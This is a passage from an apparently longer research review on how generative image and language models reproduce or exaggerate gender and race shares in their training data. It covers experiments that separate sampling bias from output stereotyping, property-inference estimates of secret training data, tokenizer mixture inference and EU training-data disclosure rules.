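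In the supplement to their paper, Girrbach and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion pushes shares towards the extremes, along an S-shaped curve like the one produced by squaring the odds. They also note that many categories that were mostly women in the training data still produced mostly images of men. This may be partly because they counted every caption that contained the category, including those that stated a gender, so D may be too high for the plain prompt "A picture of a mechanic". A curved fit increased R² by only one to three percentage points, which again shows that R² is a poor measure of exaggeration.

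The 36% of the variation that the line leaves unexplained did not necessarily come from the model either. Stable Diffusion learned from related data rather than from LAION-400M itself, and the share of women in some categories may have been different in that data. The LAION-400M figures are probably a reasonable substitute, since the same researchers found similar proportions of men and women in CC12M, another large web dataset. Words can also affect each other's associations. If "welder" often appears with "mechanic", pictures of mechanics may influence how the model draws welders, and a fit based on one category at a time would miss this.

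The fit is good evidence that categories with more women in the data tend to have more women in the outputs. Showing that the data causes this would require deliberately changing the training data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few pictures captioned with the categories showed people who weren't White.

### From the data to the population

Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Girrbach and colleagues set out to show sampling bias, which would require comparing D with P. That comparison can be uncertain, as it is for engineers. Women are about 15% of engineers in the US labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used. In the training pictures, they were 25% of engineers when pictures with any caption were counted, and 10% when only those whose captions didn't state a gender were counted. The share of women in the data is therefore either 10 percentage points above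 the US figure or 5 below it. The web also isn't limited to the United States, so the US figure is only one possible choice for P.

For countries, P is easy to find but D is hard to find. In LAION-400M, about 603,000 pictures of people have captions naming the United States, and about 602,000 have captions naming India, which has roughly four times as many inhabitants. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the dataset favours English-speaking and industrialised countries. The real imbalance could be larger, because Americans who caption their own photographs may seldom mention the country, just as caption writers seldom mention that a mechanic is a man.

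For newer image models, by contrast, the available comparisons often include the population but not the training data. Gupta and Brown found that Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed towards men than either version 1.5 or the later version 3 Medium. The differences could come from new training data, new methods or both.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, measured all three shares for the language model OLMo 7B. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training text, Dolma. The researchers took P from US labour statistics for 220 occupations. For D, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents per occupation and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned that occupation. For Q, they had the base model and two tuned versions write more than three million long-form responses to prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]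 ...".

On average, women's share was lower in the training text than in the workforce, and slightly lower still in the base model's outputs. Most of the base model's shortfall was therefore already in its data. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The tuned versions mentioned women more often, but still associated them with the occupations where they are most common in reality.

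These results depend on rough measures. A sentence such as "The engineer phoned her" counts as evidence of a woman engineer. The researchers also calculated amplification as the average of Q − D, so opposite changes cancel out. If women went from 20% to 10% of engineers and from 80% to 90% of nurses, this average would be zero, while Seshadri and colleagues' measure would give 10 points. The study is therefore better evidence about women's overall share than about how far the model exaggerates differences between occupations.

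### Later tests on open language models

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined two families of open models, OLMo 2 and the older Pythia, at many points during training. They tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version with one term changed, such as "lazy" replaced by "diligent" in a sentence about Italy. The stereotyped version's advantage tended to be larger when its words appeared together more often in the model's training text. This correlation emerged within the first few thousand training steps, and in OLMo 2 it largely persisted after post-training.

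As with the linear fit for images, the correlation shows that the data matters, but it doesn't show whether the models exaggerate patterns in the data. The researchers also compared ten copies of a Pythia model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Overall scores varied by 3.9 percentage points between the copies, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. Some of the gap between one model and its data may therefore be due to chance in training.

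Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a shift that the open data didn't explain. They asked the base version of OLMo 3 7B, and the versions from three successive stages of post-training, for stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state a gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about women 20% of the time for an occupation, these increases would raise that share to 37%, 41% and 44%.

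The rise after the first stage may partly reflect a change of prompt. The tuned versions received an instruction to write a story, while the base model received the start of a first-person description to continue. The differences between the three later stages are less certain because their margins of error overlap widely.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for the cause in the roughly 2.1 million examples that the developer used in the first stage. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Neither result is a reason to expect the odds of a woman to more than double. But these counts cover every kind of instruction and response, whereas the test asked for stories about invented workers. If the tuning data contain enough similar stories, those would match the request more closely and could have a very different share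 of women.

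## Which experiments can separate sampling bias from output stereotyping?

Researchers can separate sampling bias from output stereotyping by changing the training data, or one step in how the model uses it, and keeping everything else the same. In the earlier example, 10% of the engineers a model draws are women. The model may have copied training data with 10% women, or squared the odds in data with 25% women. Generating more pictures can't show which, because both explanations predict 10%. But if researchers retrain the model on data with a share of women they chose, the two explanations usually predict different results.

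Suppose the new data has 20% women. A model that copies the proportion will draw 20% women, while one that squares the odds will draw about 6%. With 400 pictures, the margins of error are only about 4 and 2 points, so the two results would be hard to confuse. If the retrained model squares the odds, the researchers could infer that the original 10% came from data with 25% women, provided that the developers trained and ran the original model in the same way.

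New data with equal numbers of men and women would not distinguish the two models, because even odds stay even when squared, so both would draw 50% women. Balanced data would reveal a different fault, a lean towards one gender whatever the data contains. The table also includes a model with this fault, which halves the odds of drawing a woman and would have produced the original 10% from data with about 18% women.

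| Women in the new training data | Model copies the share | Model squares the odds | Model halves the odds of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 67% |

A real model may both exaggerate and lean. A simple description of this is

log odds in the outputs = k × log odds in the data + c

where k is the strength of the exaggeration and c is the lean. Copying means that k is 1 and c is 0, and squaring means that k is 2. Retraining on two sets with different shares of women gives two equations, which are enough to find both numbers. A third set would check whether the formula fits the model at all.

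### Four tests and the access they need

Few people outside large companies can retrain a large model. The other tests in the table are cheaper because they use existing models and data.

| Test | If the model copied 10% | If the model squared the odds from 25% | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the data to 20% women and retrain | 20% | 6% | Training data, training code and computing power |
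| Compare the model after each stage of training | 10% at every stage | 25% before the stage that squares the odds, 10% after it | A saved copy from each stage |
| Turn off guidance, or set the temperature to 1 | 10% | 25% | Control of the setting |
| Use training captions that don't state a gender as prompts | 10%, as in the pictures with those captions | 10%, against 25% in the pictures with those captions | Training captions and pictures |

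Comparing stages or changing a setting works only if the tester removes the step that squares the odds. If post-training squares them, setting the temperature to 1 will leave the share at 10%, and the model will appear to reproduce its training sample faithfully. A jump to 25% is therefore good evidence of output stereotyping, but an unchanged share rules out only the step that the tester removed.

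The auditor also has to know which temperature setting is neutral. Suppose an auditor can double a model's temperature but can't see what it was before. Doubling it takes the square root of the odds, so output that was 10% women (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 25% women (odds of 1 to 3). The auditor would see the same change whether the model had been squaring the odds in its training sample at a temperature of 0.5 or copying them at a temperature of 1.

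The caption test requires choosing D. The two values in this example come from Stable Diffusion's training pictures of engineers, one counting all captions and the other counting only those that don't mention gender. Researchers could test whether the captions cause the difference by deleting the gender words and retraining on the same pictures. If the captions are the cause, a plain request for an engineer should then produce about 25% women.

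Captions might also explain a puzzle in *DIMCIM* (2025), which compared generated pictures of everyday things with pictures from the training dataset CC12M. The frequencies of traits in the two sets were closely correlated (0.85). One exception was flying birds, which were fairly common in the training pictures but didn't appear when the prompt just asked for a bird. *DIMCIM* concludes that adding more such pictures may not be enough. It selected training pictures by how well they matched the word "bird", so if people usually mention in captions that a bird is flying, the model may have learned to draw flying birds only on request.

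### Models trained on known proportions

The closest real case of resampling and retraining is *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022). It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator trained to produce pictures that a second network classifies as real. The researchers built three sets of 12,000 face photographs, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people appeared Black and the rest white. They trained a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA on each set, then paid online workers to label 1,000 faces from each trained model.

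In all three cases, the training share was within the 95% margin of error for the outputs. The results count against a model that squares the odds, which would have turned 20% into about 6%, and against one with a strong lean, which would not have produced 50% from the balanced set.

The results changed when the researchers used truncation, which improves GAN pictures by keeping the model's random inputs close to their average. They tested this on a model trained on FFHQ, a popular set of face photographs of which about 4% appeared to show Black people. The outputs kept that share without truncation, but it fell to zero with strong truncation. In the model trained on 80% Black faces, truncation instead raised the share of Black faces even further. Truncation therefore increased the majority group's share in both models, which corresponds to a k greater than 1 in the formula above rather than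 a lean.

Online workers also rated white faces as better pictures than Black faces, in both real photographs and generated images. Developers who tuned a model on ratings like these could bias it toward white faces even if its original training data had no such bias.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer diffusion models in a similarly controlled setting, with no prompts or guidance. They used CelebA, which has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits, and DeepFashion, which has more than 800,000 pictures of clothes. They studied 26 traits from DeepFashion. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and compared them with real photographs that they had held back.

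The same classifier labelled both sets of pictures, so many of its errors cancelled out. Its accuracy averaged about 91%. The average shifts were small, especially for clear-cut traits (see the previous section).

The same slight change in the pictures can produce a much larger measured shift in one trait than in another, depending on how many pictures score near the classifier's dividing line. Suppose the classifier scores smiles from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as smiling. If real faces are spread evenly over the scale and the model makes every smile 3 points weaker, the share of smiling faces will fall from 50% to 47%. Scores for glasses are mostly close to 0 or 100, so a 3-point change would move almost no faces across the line. In the study, smiling and looking young were among the traits with many pictures near the line. Being male was among those with few, so measured shifts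 in gender should be more trustworthy than shifts in age.

An average in percentage points can hide a large proportional change in a rare trait. The clear-cut traits included baldness and double chins. If 2% of the photographs showed one of these and the model produced it in 1.3% of its pictures, the shift would be 0.7 points, but the trait would be about a third less common.

### Changing a setting or a stage

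Roos and colleagues trained small models on pictures with a known imbalance. A model that reduced the imbalance could exaggerate it instead when guidance was stronger. More sampling steps had a similar effect, for example in models trained on handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to their digit.

Roos and colleagues suggest using a very large number of steps to see what the model learned, because the program then follows the model's equations almost exactly. They think that with only a few steps, numerical errors push some pictures away from the common pattern. If so, a model that seems to have reduced the imbalance in its data may only have been run with too few steps.

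Their experiment with faces also shows how much the conclusion depends on D. According to the main text, 95% of the young people in the training photographs were women and 95% of the old people were men, but a figure caption gives 99.5%. Outputs with an imbalance of 97% would exaggerate the training imbalance if the first figure is right, but reduce it if the second is.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* splits a model's total bias into two parts. Guidance bias is the change in Q between a reference setting and the setting in use, and model bias is the gap between Q at the reference setting and the target. The split assumes that an ordinary model without guidance follows its training data. This is reasonable for the models Zhang and colleagues trained, because the shifts they found were small, but nobody can check it for a model whose training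 data is secret. In a model of celebrity faces, guidance alone changed the share of women by 21 percentage points among smiling people and by 39 among blond people.

The same study also changed what guidance compares each picture with. The guidance formula predicts no effect on gender when pictures made with and without the prompt have the same share of women. Across 25 occupations, the share at which guidance had no effect was 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for a version of FLUX.2, which suggests that both models drew mostly women without a prompt. When the researchers shifted the version without a prompt towards men, these figures fell to 52% and 50%, as the formula predicts.

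This helps to explain how a model can reverse a majority. Suppose a model has learned that 55% of the people in some occupation are women, but 63% of the people it draws without a prompt are women. Because the occupation's share is lower, guidance pushes it down further. At a guidance setting of 4, the default for this version of FLUX.2, the formula would reduce the share of women in pictures of that occupation to 31%.

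Researchers can run a similar test on language models when developers publish a copy from each stage of training, as with the OLMo-2 versions that Jang and colleagues compared. Gadhia and colleagues varied both the stage and the temperature when they asked OLMo 3 for stories about workers. Their results imply that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 multiplied the odds that a worker was a woman by about 0.4. The first stage of post-training had an effect of roughly the same size in the opposite direction. Comparing a base model at one temperature with a tuned model at another could therefore be badly misleading.

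The statistical analysis assumed that each training stage multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor in every occupation. It can therefore measure an overall shift towards women, but not whether a stage also exaggerated the differences between occupations. Even a clear change between two stages could come from the new data, the new training method or both, because each stage introduces both. To separate these causes, researchers would have to repeat the stage with different data.

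### Changing what goes into the data

OpenAI changed the sampling process when it filtered the training pictures for its image model DALL·E 2. It reported in 2022 that the two GLIDE models described earlier, one trained on the full collection and one on the filtered version, had the same training settings. Since only the data differed, filtering is the most likely reason the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men for "a ceo", though with only one model of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

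OpenAI then repaired the data by reweighting it. In the account's example, half of the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs then make up only a third of the remaining pictures, and counting each remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance.

For real pictures, nobody has to list the affected categories. OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. If a picture has an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, pictures like it are four times more common in the unfiltered collection than in the filtered one, so it gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter tends to remove.

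With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in captions were both within about 1% of their values before filtering. OpenAI later reported that making the filters less selective for DALL·E 3 had reduced that model's bias against generating women.

The repair shows that filtering mattered, but not whether the model copied or exaggerated the proportions in its data. In the cat and dog example, filtering would reduce dogs from 50% of outputs to 33% for a model that copies, and to 20% for one that squares the odds. Reweighting would bring both back to 50%.

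The average effect of the filters also does not easily explain the size of the change for "a ceo". Suppose women were 25% of the chief executives in the original pictures. If the filters removed 14% of the women and 6% of the men, in line with their effect on those words in captions, the women's share would fall to about 23%. If the model then squared the odds, their share of the outputs would fall from 10% to 8.5%. Both falls are smaller than a change from mostly men to almost only men. The filters may have removed a far larger share of women among chief executives than among people in general, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for that group.

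The weights also correct only for the filtering, so the reweighted data keeps any sampling bias that was in the original collection.

An experiment that changes the training text needs a control, because the change can affect a model for reasons unrelated to the trait being studied. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small language models on text in which every sentence with a gendered word also had a copy with the gender switched, which made the text about 59% longer. As a control, it trained another model on text with the same number of added sentences, but these were repeats of randomly chosen ones. The gender-balanced text clearly limited the growth of bias, while the repeated sentences had only a small effect. This is good evidence that the balance, not the extra text, made the difference. But because the new text was balanced, a model that copies the bias in its training text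 and one that exaggerates it would both have become less biased.

Changing only part of the training takes less computation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from saved copies of OLMo 2 and continued training on an edited version of the next stretch of its training text. In documents that mentioned certain professions, they changed every "he" to "she" or the reverse, to weaken the stereotype. They then gave the model sentences about two workers and asked which worker a pronoun referred to. The edits reduced the model's tendency to answer correctly only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, at both model sizes and for both male and female stereotypes.

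This method needs unusually full access, including the exact order of the training text and the internal state of the training program. Even then, repeating an identical stretch of training gave slightly different models, so the researchers ran each version several times. They stress that finding an effect doesn't show that the edited words are the only cause. The test also measures how a model interprets pronouns, not how often it describes an engineer as a woman.

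### Fine-tuning on people's answers

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested whether language models inevitably produce less variety than the people they imitate. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If 80% of a group answers yes and 20% answers no, the collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

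The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by people's. It is above 1 when the model's answers vary less than people's and below 1 when they vary more. In this example, a model that always answered yes would have an R of 1/0.68 = 1.47, and one that split its answers evenly would have an R of 0.5/0.68 = 0.74.

The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, with about 2 to 4 billion parameters each. They trained them on answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, telling the model which demographic group to answer for. They then calculated R for each of the more than 34,000 combinations of question and group that had at least 60 respondents.

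| Model | Median R before fine-tuning, across the three surveys | Median R with the most fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05 to 2.42 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 to 2.92 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 to 2.02 | 1.00 to 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 to 1.10 | 0.99 to 1.02 |

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples could move a model's variety further from the right value. Qwen3.5 2B started with almost the right variety on the General Social Survey, but its median R rose to 2.22 after such fine-tuning. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the right value on every survey. In a second experiment, the models wrote computer programs and the researchers measured how similar the programs were. Both Qwen models began with more variety than human programmers and both Gemma models with less, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

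Limited data can produce errors in either direction. If the same training is repeated many times on different samples, the average error in the collision probability is

V + Σb² + 2Σpb

Here p is the true share of each answer, b is the average error in the model's share for that answer, and V is the variance of the model's share between training runs, summed over all answers. V and Σb² can't be negative, so they can only reduce the outputs' variety relative to the population's, while 2Σpb can reduce or increase it.

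For example, suppose the true share of yes answers is 80%, and half of the runs give 90% while the other half give 70%. The models are right on average, but V is 0.02, so the collision probability averages 0.70 instead of 0.68. If every run instead gives an even split, Σb² is 0.18 and 2Σpb is −0.36, so the collision probability is 0.18 too low.

R measures only variety. A model that answered yes 20% of the time and no 80% of the time would have an R of exactly 1 in the earlier example, even though it had reversed the group's opinion. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and people's. The median distance was between 0.32 and 0.76 before fine-tuning and between 0.06 and 0.11 afterward, so the models also came closer to giving each answer as often as people did. Both measures also improved when the models were compared with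 respondents whose data the researchers had left out of training.

These results are strong evidence that training on examples needn't make a model's answers too uniform. They don't show why the answers were too uniform to begin with, because fine-tuning on new data can overwrite the effects of a skewed sample just as well as those of earlier tuning. Skobelev and colleagues also point out that training on preferences has a different goal from imitating people. The answers that score best may be less varied than people's, and in that case more data wouldn't close the gap.

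The researchers compared the models with the respondents' unweighted answers, so an R of 1 means that a model's answers are as varied as those of the survey's sample, which may differ from the population.

### When a gap has no single division

Most of these experiments used small models, and size can affect the results. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts in a small diffusion model than in a large one trained on the same photographs. This is mildly encouraging for larger models, but commercial image generators also use prompts, guidance and post-training, which Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out.

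Testing one factor at a time can also miss how factors interact. Roos and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such interactions because they often varied only one setting at a time. For instance, the effect of guidance on women's share depends on how many women the model draws with and without the prompt, which in turn depends on the data.

When causes interact like this, even a complete set of experiments can't divide a gap between them in only one way. Suppose that women are 20% of real engineers and 10% of those in the training data, and that the model squares the odds. Researchers retrain it with correct data, with the squaring removed, and with both changes:

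| | Model copies the share | Model squares the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Data with 20% women | 20% | 5.9% |
| Data with 10% women | 10% | 1.2% |

The faulty model's outputs are 1.2% women, 18.8 points too few. If the researchers correct the data first, the share rises by 4.7 points, and removing the squaring adds the other 14.1. If they remove the squaring first, the share rises by 8.8 points, and correcting the data adds 10. The skewed sample therefore accounts for either 4.7 or 10 of the 18.8 points, depending on the order. The formula that splits Q − P at D always gives 10 points, but only because it measures the sample's effect as if the model copied its data. Averaging the two figures would also be a convention.

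According to the table, removing the squaring alone would raise the share of women to 10%, while correcting the data alone would raise it to 5.9%. A developer who could make only one of these repairs should therefore remove the squaring.

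## What can outsiders learn about training data that is kept secret?

Outsiders can learn some things about secret training data quite precisely, such as the mix of languages in the data used to build a language model's vocabulary. Their estimates of who appears in the data are much less reliable, because they depend on assumptions about how training data affects the model's outputs. The experiments in the previous section require the data, saved copies of the model or control of its settings. People without that access must rely on indirect evidence, and each kind depends on a different assumption.

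### Estimating a share from generated samples

Security researchers use the term property inference for estimating how common a trait is in a model's training set. They usually treat it as an attack because, for example, a hospital that releases a chatbot trained on its records may not want outsiders to work out what fraction of its patients have HIV. An auditor could use the same technique to measure D.

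The simplest way to estimate how common a trait is in secret training data is to generate many samples from the model, label each one for the trait, and take the share that have it as the estimate. This method uses the distribution of the model's outputs, Q, in place of the distribution of the training data, D.

In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 40 image or table generators for each of five tasks, using data in which between 30% and 70% of examples had the trait being inferred, and generated 20,000 samples from each. In *PriSampler*, Hu and Pang (2023) tested 20 diffusion models trained on celebrity photographs, 10% to 50% of which showed men. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open language models on patient-doctor conversations in which 30%, 50% or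 70% of the patients were women.

The last column of the table gives the average error of someone who ignored the model and always guessed the middle of the range.

| Models and trait | Average error of the estimate | Error from always guessing the middle |
|---|---|---|
| GANs, men among celebrities | 2.4 points | 12 points |
| GANs, young adults among Asian faces | 9.7 points | 12 points |
| Diffusion models, men among celebrities | 1.0 to 3.9 points | 12 points |
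| Language models trained on whole conversations, women among patients | 1.1 to 3.8 points | 13 points |
| Language models trained only on the doctors' replies, women among patients | 14.5 to 26.8 points | 13 points |

The method clearly works in three of the five rows. Labelling errors probably explain part of the poor result for age, since the program that classified age was right only about 80% of the time. If it were equally accurate for both age groups, a true share of 30% would be measured as 38%.

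Labelling can introduce much larger errors than that. When Zhou and colleagues applied a ready-made gender classifier to the output of GANs trained on Asian faces, they estimated that the training set was 59% men, when it was actually 30%. The same classifier labelled 56% of the training photographs as men, so the GANs had changed the labelled share by only about three points, and nearly all of the error came from the classifier.

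The last row has a different cause. A model trained only on the doctors' replies learns little about how to write the patients' messages, which is where a patient's gender usually appears. In samples from one of these models, Llama 1, about 66% of the patients were women, while the true share was 30%. Before fine-tuning, 64% of the patients it wrote about were women. The samples mostly reflected what the model had learned earlier, so an auditor who used them to estimate the share of women in the hospital's data would have been wrong by 36 points.

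Accuracy also depended on the topic. With models trained on a different set of these conversations, Huang and colleagues estimated the share of patients with mental disorders to within 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. For childbirth, the topic of only 10.6% of the conversations, the errors were 4.6 to 8 points. They suspect that the original models had learned to avoid the subject.

All of these studies examined easier cases than a commercial image generator. The GANs and diffusion models took no written prompts, and nobody had tuned them on ratings or added words to requests. The language-model results concern the small fine-tuning set the models learned from last, not the huge collection of text they were first trained on.

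### Comparison models and the circle they leave

A more elaborate method accounts for distortion. The researcher trains comparison models, which security researchers call shadow models, on data with known shares and records how their outputs change with the share. The researcher then uses that relationship to estimate D from the outputs of the model whose training data is secret.

Huang and colleagues trained at least 35 comparison models for each language model they tested, with seven different shares of women, from 20% to 80%. They looked for words whose frequency rose or fell with that share, such as "his" or "ovaries". For the difficult models trained only on doctors' replies, this method reduced the average error to between 8.5 and 13 points.

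But the researchers knew the target's base model, its training method and how many conversations it was trained on. They also had similar conversations to train their own models on. When they gave up only the first advantage, by using Llama 3 to study a target based on Llama 1, the errors at true shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to about 20, the same error they would have got by always guessing 50%. Changing the base model made little difference for models trained on whole conversations.

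To estimate the makeup of secret training data from a model's outputs, an outsider has to know how the model distorts that data. Suppose 10% of the engineers a secret model draws are women. If an auditor's comparison models reproduce the proportions in their own training data, the auditor would estimate that 10% of the engineers in the secret data are women. If the comparison models instead square the odds, so that 1 to 3 becomes 1 to 9, the estimate would be 25%. Each estimate is correct only if the secret model treats its data as the comparison models do, and the auditor can't check that without the secret data.

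Training more comparison models gives the auditor more precise knowledge of those models. That knowledge may still not apply to the company's model, because the company may use a filter, a reward or a rewriting step that the comparison models lack.

Developers can also deliberately stop a model's outputs from reflecting the proportions in its training data. Hu and Pang proposed a way to steer a finished diffusion model, as it generates pictures, towards whatever share its owner chooses, such as 50% men. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, used post-training. They took Llama 1 models fine-tuned on whole patient conversations and rewarded outputs about whichever gender was below a target of 50%. The training conversations stayed the same, but the average error in estimating their gender split from samples rose from 3.5 points to 13.6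 with one training method and 17.4 with another, which is about as inaccurate as guessing.

The tuning did not completely conceal the original share. The errors were smaller, at 7.6 and 11.7 points, with prompts that the researchers had not used in the tuning. Comparison models that relied on word frequencies still came within about 7 or 8 points, because some words, such as "her", remained closely tied to the original share. Tuning that changes one percentage may leave other traces of the data, but an outsider needs very similar comparison models to interpret them.

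Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could hide demographic biases that ought to be visible. Corrections made for fairness, like OpenAI's to DALL·E 2, can also hide such biases unintentionally.

### Do similar models point to similar data?

When models from several companies share a pattern, it may come from training data they have in common. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* makes this argument about four Western and four Chinese image models. The study generated 56,000 faces by asking each model for a portrait of a person, either with no emotion or with one of six, such as "angry".

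Naming an emotion in the prompt changed the mix of ages, races and genders among the faces. On average across the eight models, prompting for an angry person reduced the share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 54%. Prompting for a disgusted person raised the share of White faces from 49% to 81%. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness all produced more men, in both the Western and the Chinese group.

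The researchers think this agreement points to training data as the main cause, since the two groups presumably learned from different collections in different languages, but they say they have not established the mechanism. The Chinese models' training data in particular has had little outside scrutiny, so researchers can only presume that it even differs from the Western data.

For prompts without an emotion, the similarity between the Western and Chinese models' averages is poor evidence of a common source. Women were on average 38% of the faces from the Western models and 47% of those from the Chinese ones, but the figures for individual models ranged from 3% to 95%. When models vary this much, group averages can be close by chance. If we ignore geography and put FLUX, Proteus, Hunyuan and Kolors in one group and the other four models in another, the averages are even closer, at 42% and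 43%.

The shift with emotion is more impressive because it went in the same direction in both groups. Similar data would explain it, but so would other things the models have in common. Their developers may have used some of the same public datasets, the same software for interpreting prompts, or pictures generated by one another's models. People who rate pictures in different countries may also have similar tastes.

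Guidance could also explain the agreement, since all eight are diffusion models and the researchers ran them at their default settings. Suppose that middle-aged people are 30% of the angry people in the training pictures and 20% of all the people in them. According to the guidance formula, a model that had learned these shares perfectly would make 68% of angry people middle-aged at a guidance setting of 4. Eight models could therefore agree on a strong pattern even if their data contained only a weak one. Their agreement would be evidence of the pattern's direction in the data, but not of its size.

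The labelling program is a less likely explanation, though an angry expression could lead software to label a face as older or more masculine. When the researchers tested the program on generated faces with known descriptions, its accuracy for gender was at least 97% for every emotion, and its errors for age were small and stable.

A single output share can reveal little about training data, as the Chinese model Kolors shows. When a gender-neutral prompt was in English, 46% of the people Kolors drew were women, but when an equivalent prompt was in Chinese, only 0.3% were, even though the training data was the same. The researchers suggest that Chinese captions may associate ordinary words for a person with pictures of men, or that the developer balanced the model's outputs only for English prompts. The outputs are consistent with both explanations. If the first is correct, the Chinese result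 is the better guide to the images with Chinese captions, but if the second is correct, the English result is misleading about all of the data.

### Asking the model

If an outsider asks a language model what share of the engineers in its training data were women, the model may answer with a published statistic. For example, a model whose training text includes the statistic that women are 20% of engineers can repeat that figure even if women were only 10% of the engineers described in the text. No single training example contains the share for the whole collection unless someone wrote it down, so the model may have no such figure to repeat. A model's description of a distribution can also differ from what it produces, as GPT-4o's failure to follow a 70/30 split showed.

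Huang and colleagues tested whether asking a model can reveal what is in its training data, using models whose data they knew. Llama 1's answers about the share of female patients were off by about 23 percentage points when the true share was 30%, 4 points when it was 50% and 19 points when it was 70%. A model that always answered slightly more than 50% would have made similar errors. Pythia, another of the models, gave no answer.

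Llama 1's correct answers were no more trustworthy than its wrong ones, because someone without the data could not tell them apart. When the researchers asked it what percentage of patients had digestive disorders, its answer was within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure of 12.7%. For childbirth, it was off by 9 points, and the true figure was only 10.6%.

### What a tokenizer reveals

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer divides it into common chunks, which may be whole words or parts of words. Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep everything else secret, because customers need it to estimate what a request will cost.

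Most tokenizers learn their chunks from a large sample of text by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which are roughly letters in English, and merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into one chunk. It then counts again and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that this order contains information about the text, because each merged pair must have been the most frequent one when it was merged.

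Here is a simplified example with invented counts. Per thousand pairs, "th" occurs 30 times in English and once in Spanish, "de" occurs 5 times in English and 25 times in Spanish, and "in" occurs 20 times in English and 8 times in Spanish. Let a be the share of English in the sample. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "de", then

30a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 5a + 25(1 − a)

which means that English made up at least 49% of the sample. If it merged "de" before "in", then

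5a + 25(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 8(1 − a)

which means that English made up at most 53%. Two merges have already narrowed the answer to four points. Hayase and colleagues combined the conditions from thousands of merges and looked for the mix of languages that came closest to satisfying all of them.

They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was around 0.02 percentage points. It was a little over one point with five kinds of English source, such as books, web pages and scientific papers, because these sources are harder to tell apart by their letter pairs.

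Applied to real tokenizers, the method suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-2's on text that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on text that was 63% computer code, and GPT-4o's on text that was 39% in languages other than English. These models are all older, but the method doesn't depend on a model's age.

Tokenizers avoid the circularity that defeats property inference because the method byte-pair encoding uses to turn text into merges is public, and developers don't tune the merges afterwards on human ratings. Using a tokenizer to learn about a model's training data still requires assuming that both were trained on similar text. Hayase and colleagues say that the two should ideally match, but a developer may design a tokenizer with future models in mind or borrow one. The first 100,000 merges in the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they are evidence about text that OpenAI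 chose.

The results also measure languages in bytes, which favours scripts that need several bytes for each character. They reveal very little about people, because text about women engineers and text about men engineers have almost the same letter pairs. The exceptions come from a few words such as "she" and "his", which also occur in text about everyone else. For an image model, a tokenizer could at most reveal something about captions.

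### What the law makes developers disclose

Two recent laws require developers to publish information about training data. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the official form for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must complete the form before they put a model on the EU market.

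The general part of the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, the types of data, their overall size and "other characteristics". A provider could describe who appears in the data under that last heading, but a general description would not give the share of women among pictures captioned "engineer", which an auditor needs for D.

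The form also asks for the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. An outsider could collect pictures from the same sites and label the people in them to estimate roughly what the developer started with. This would not show which pictures the developer kept or how much weight each one had in training.

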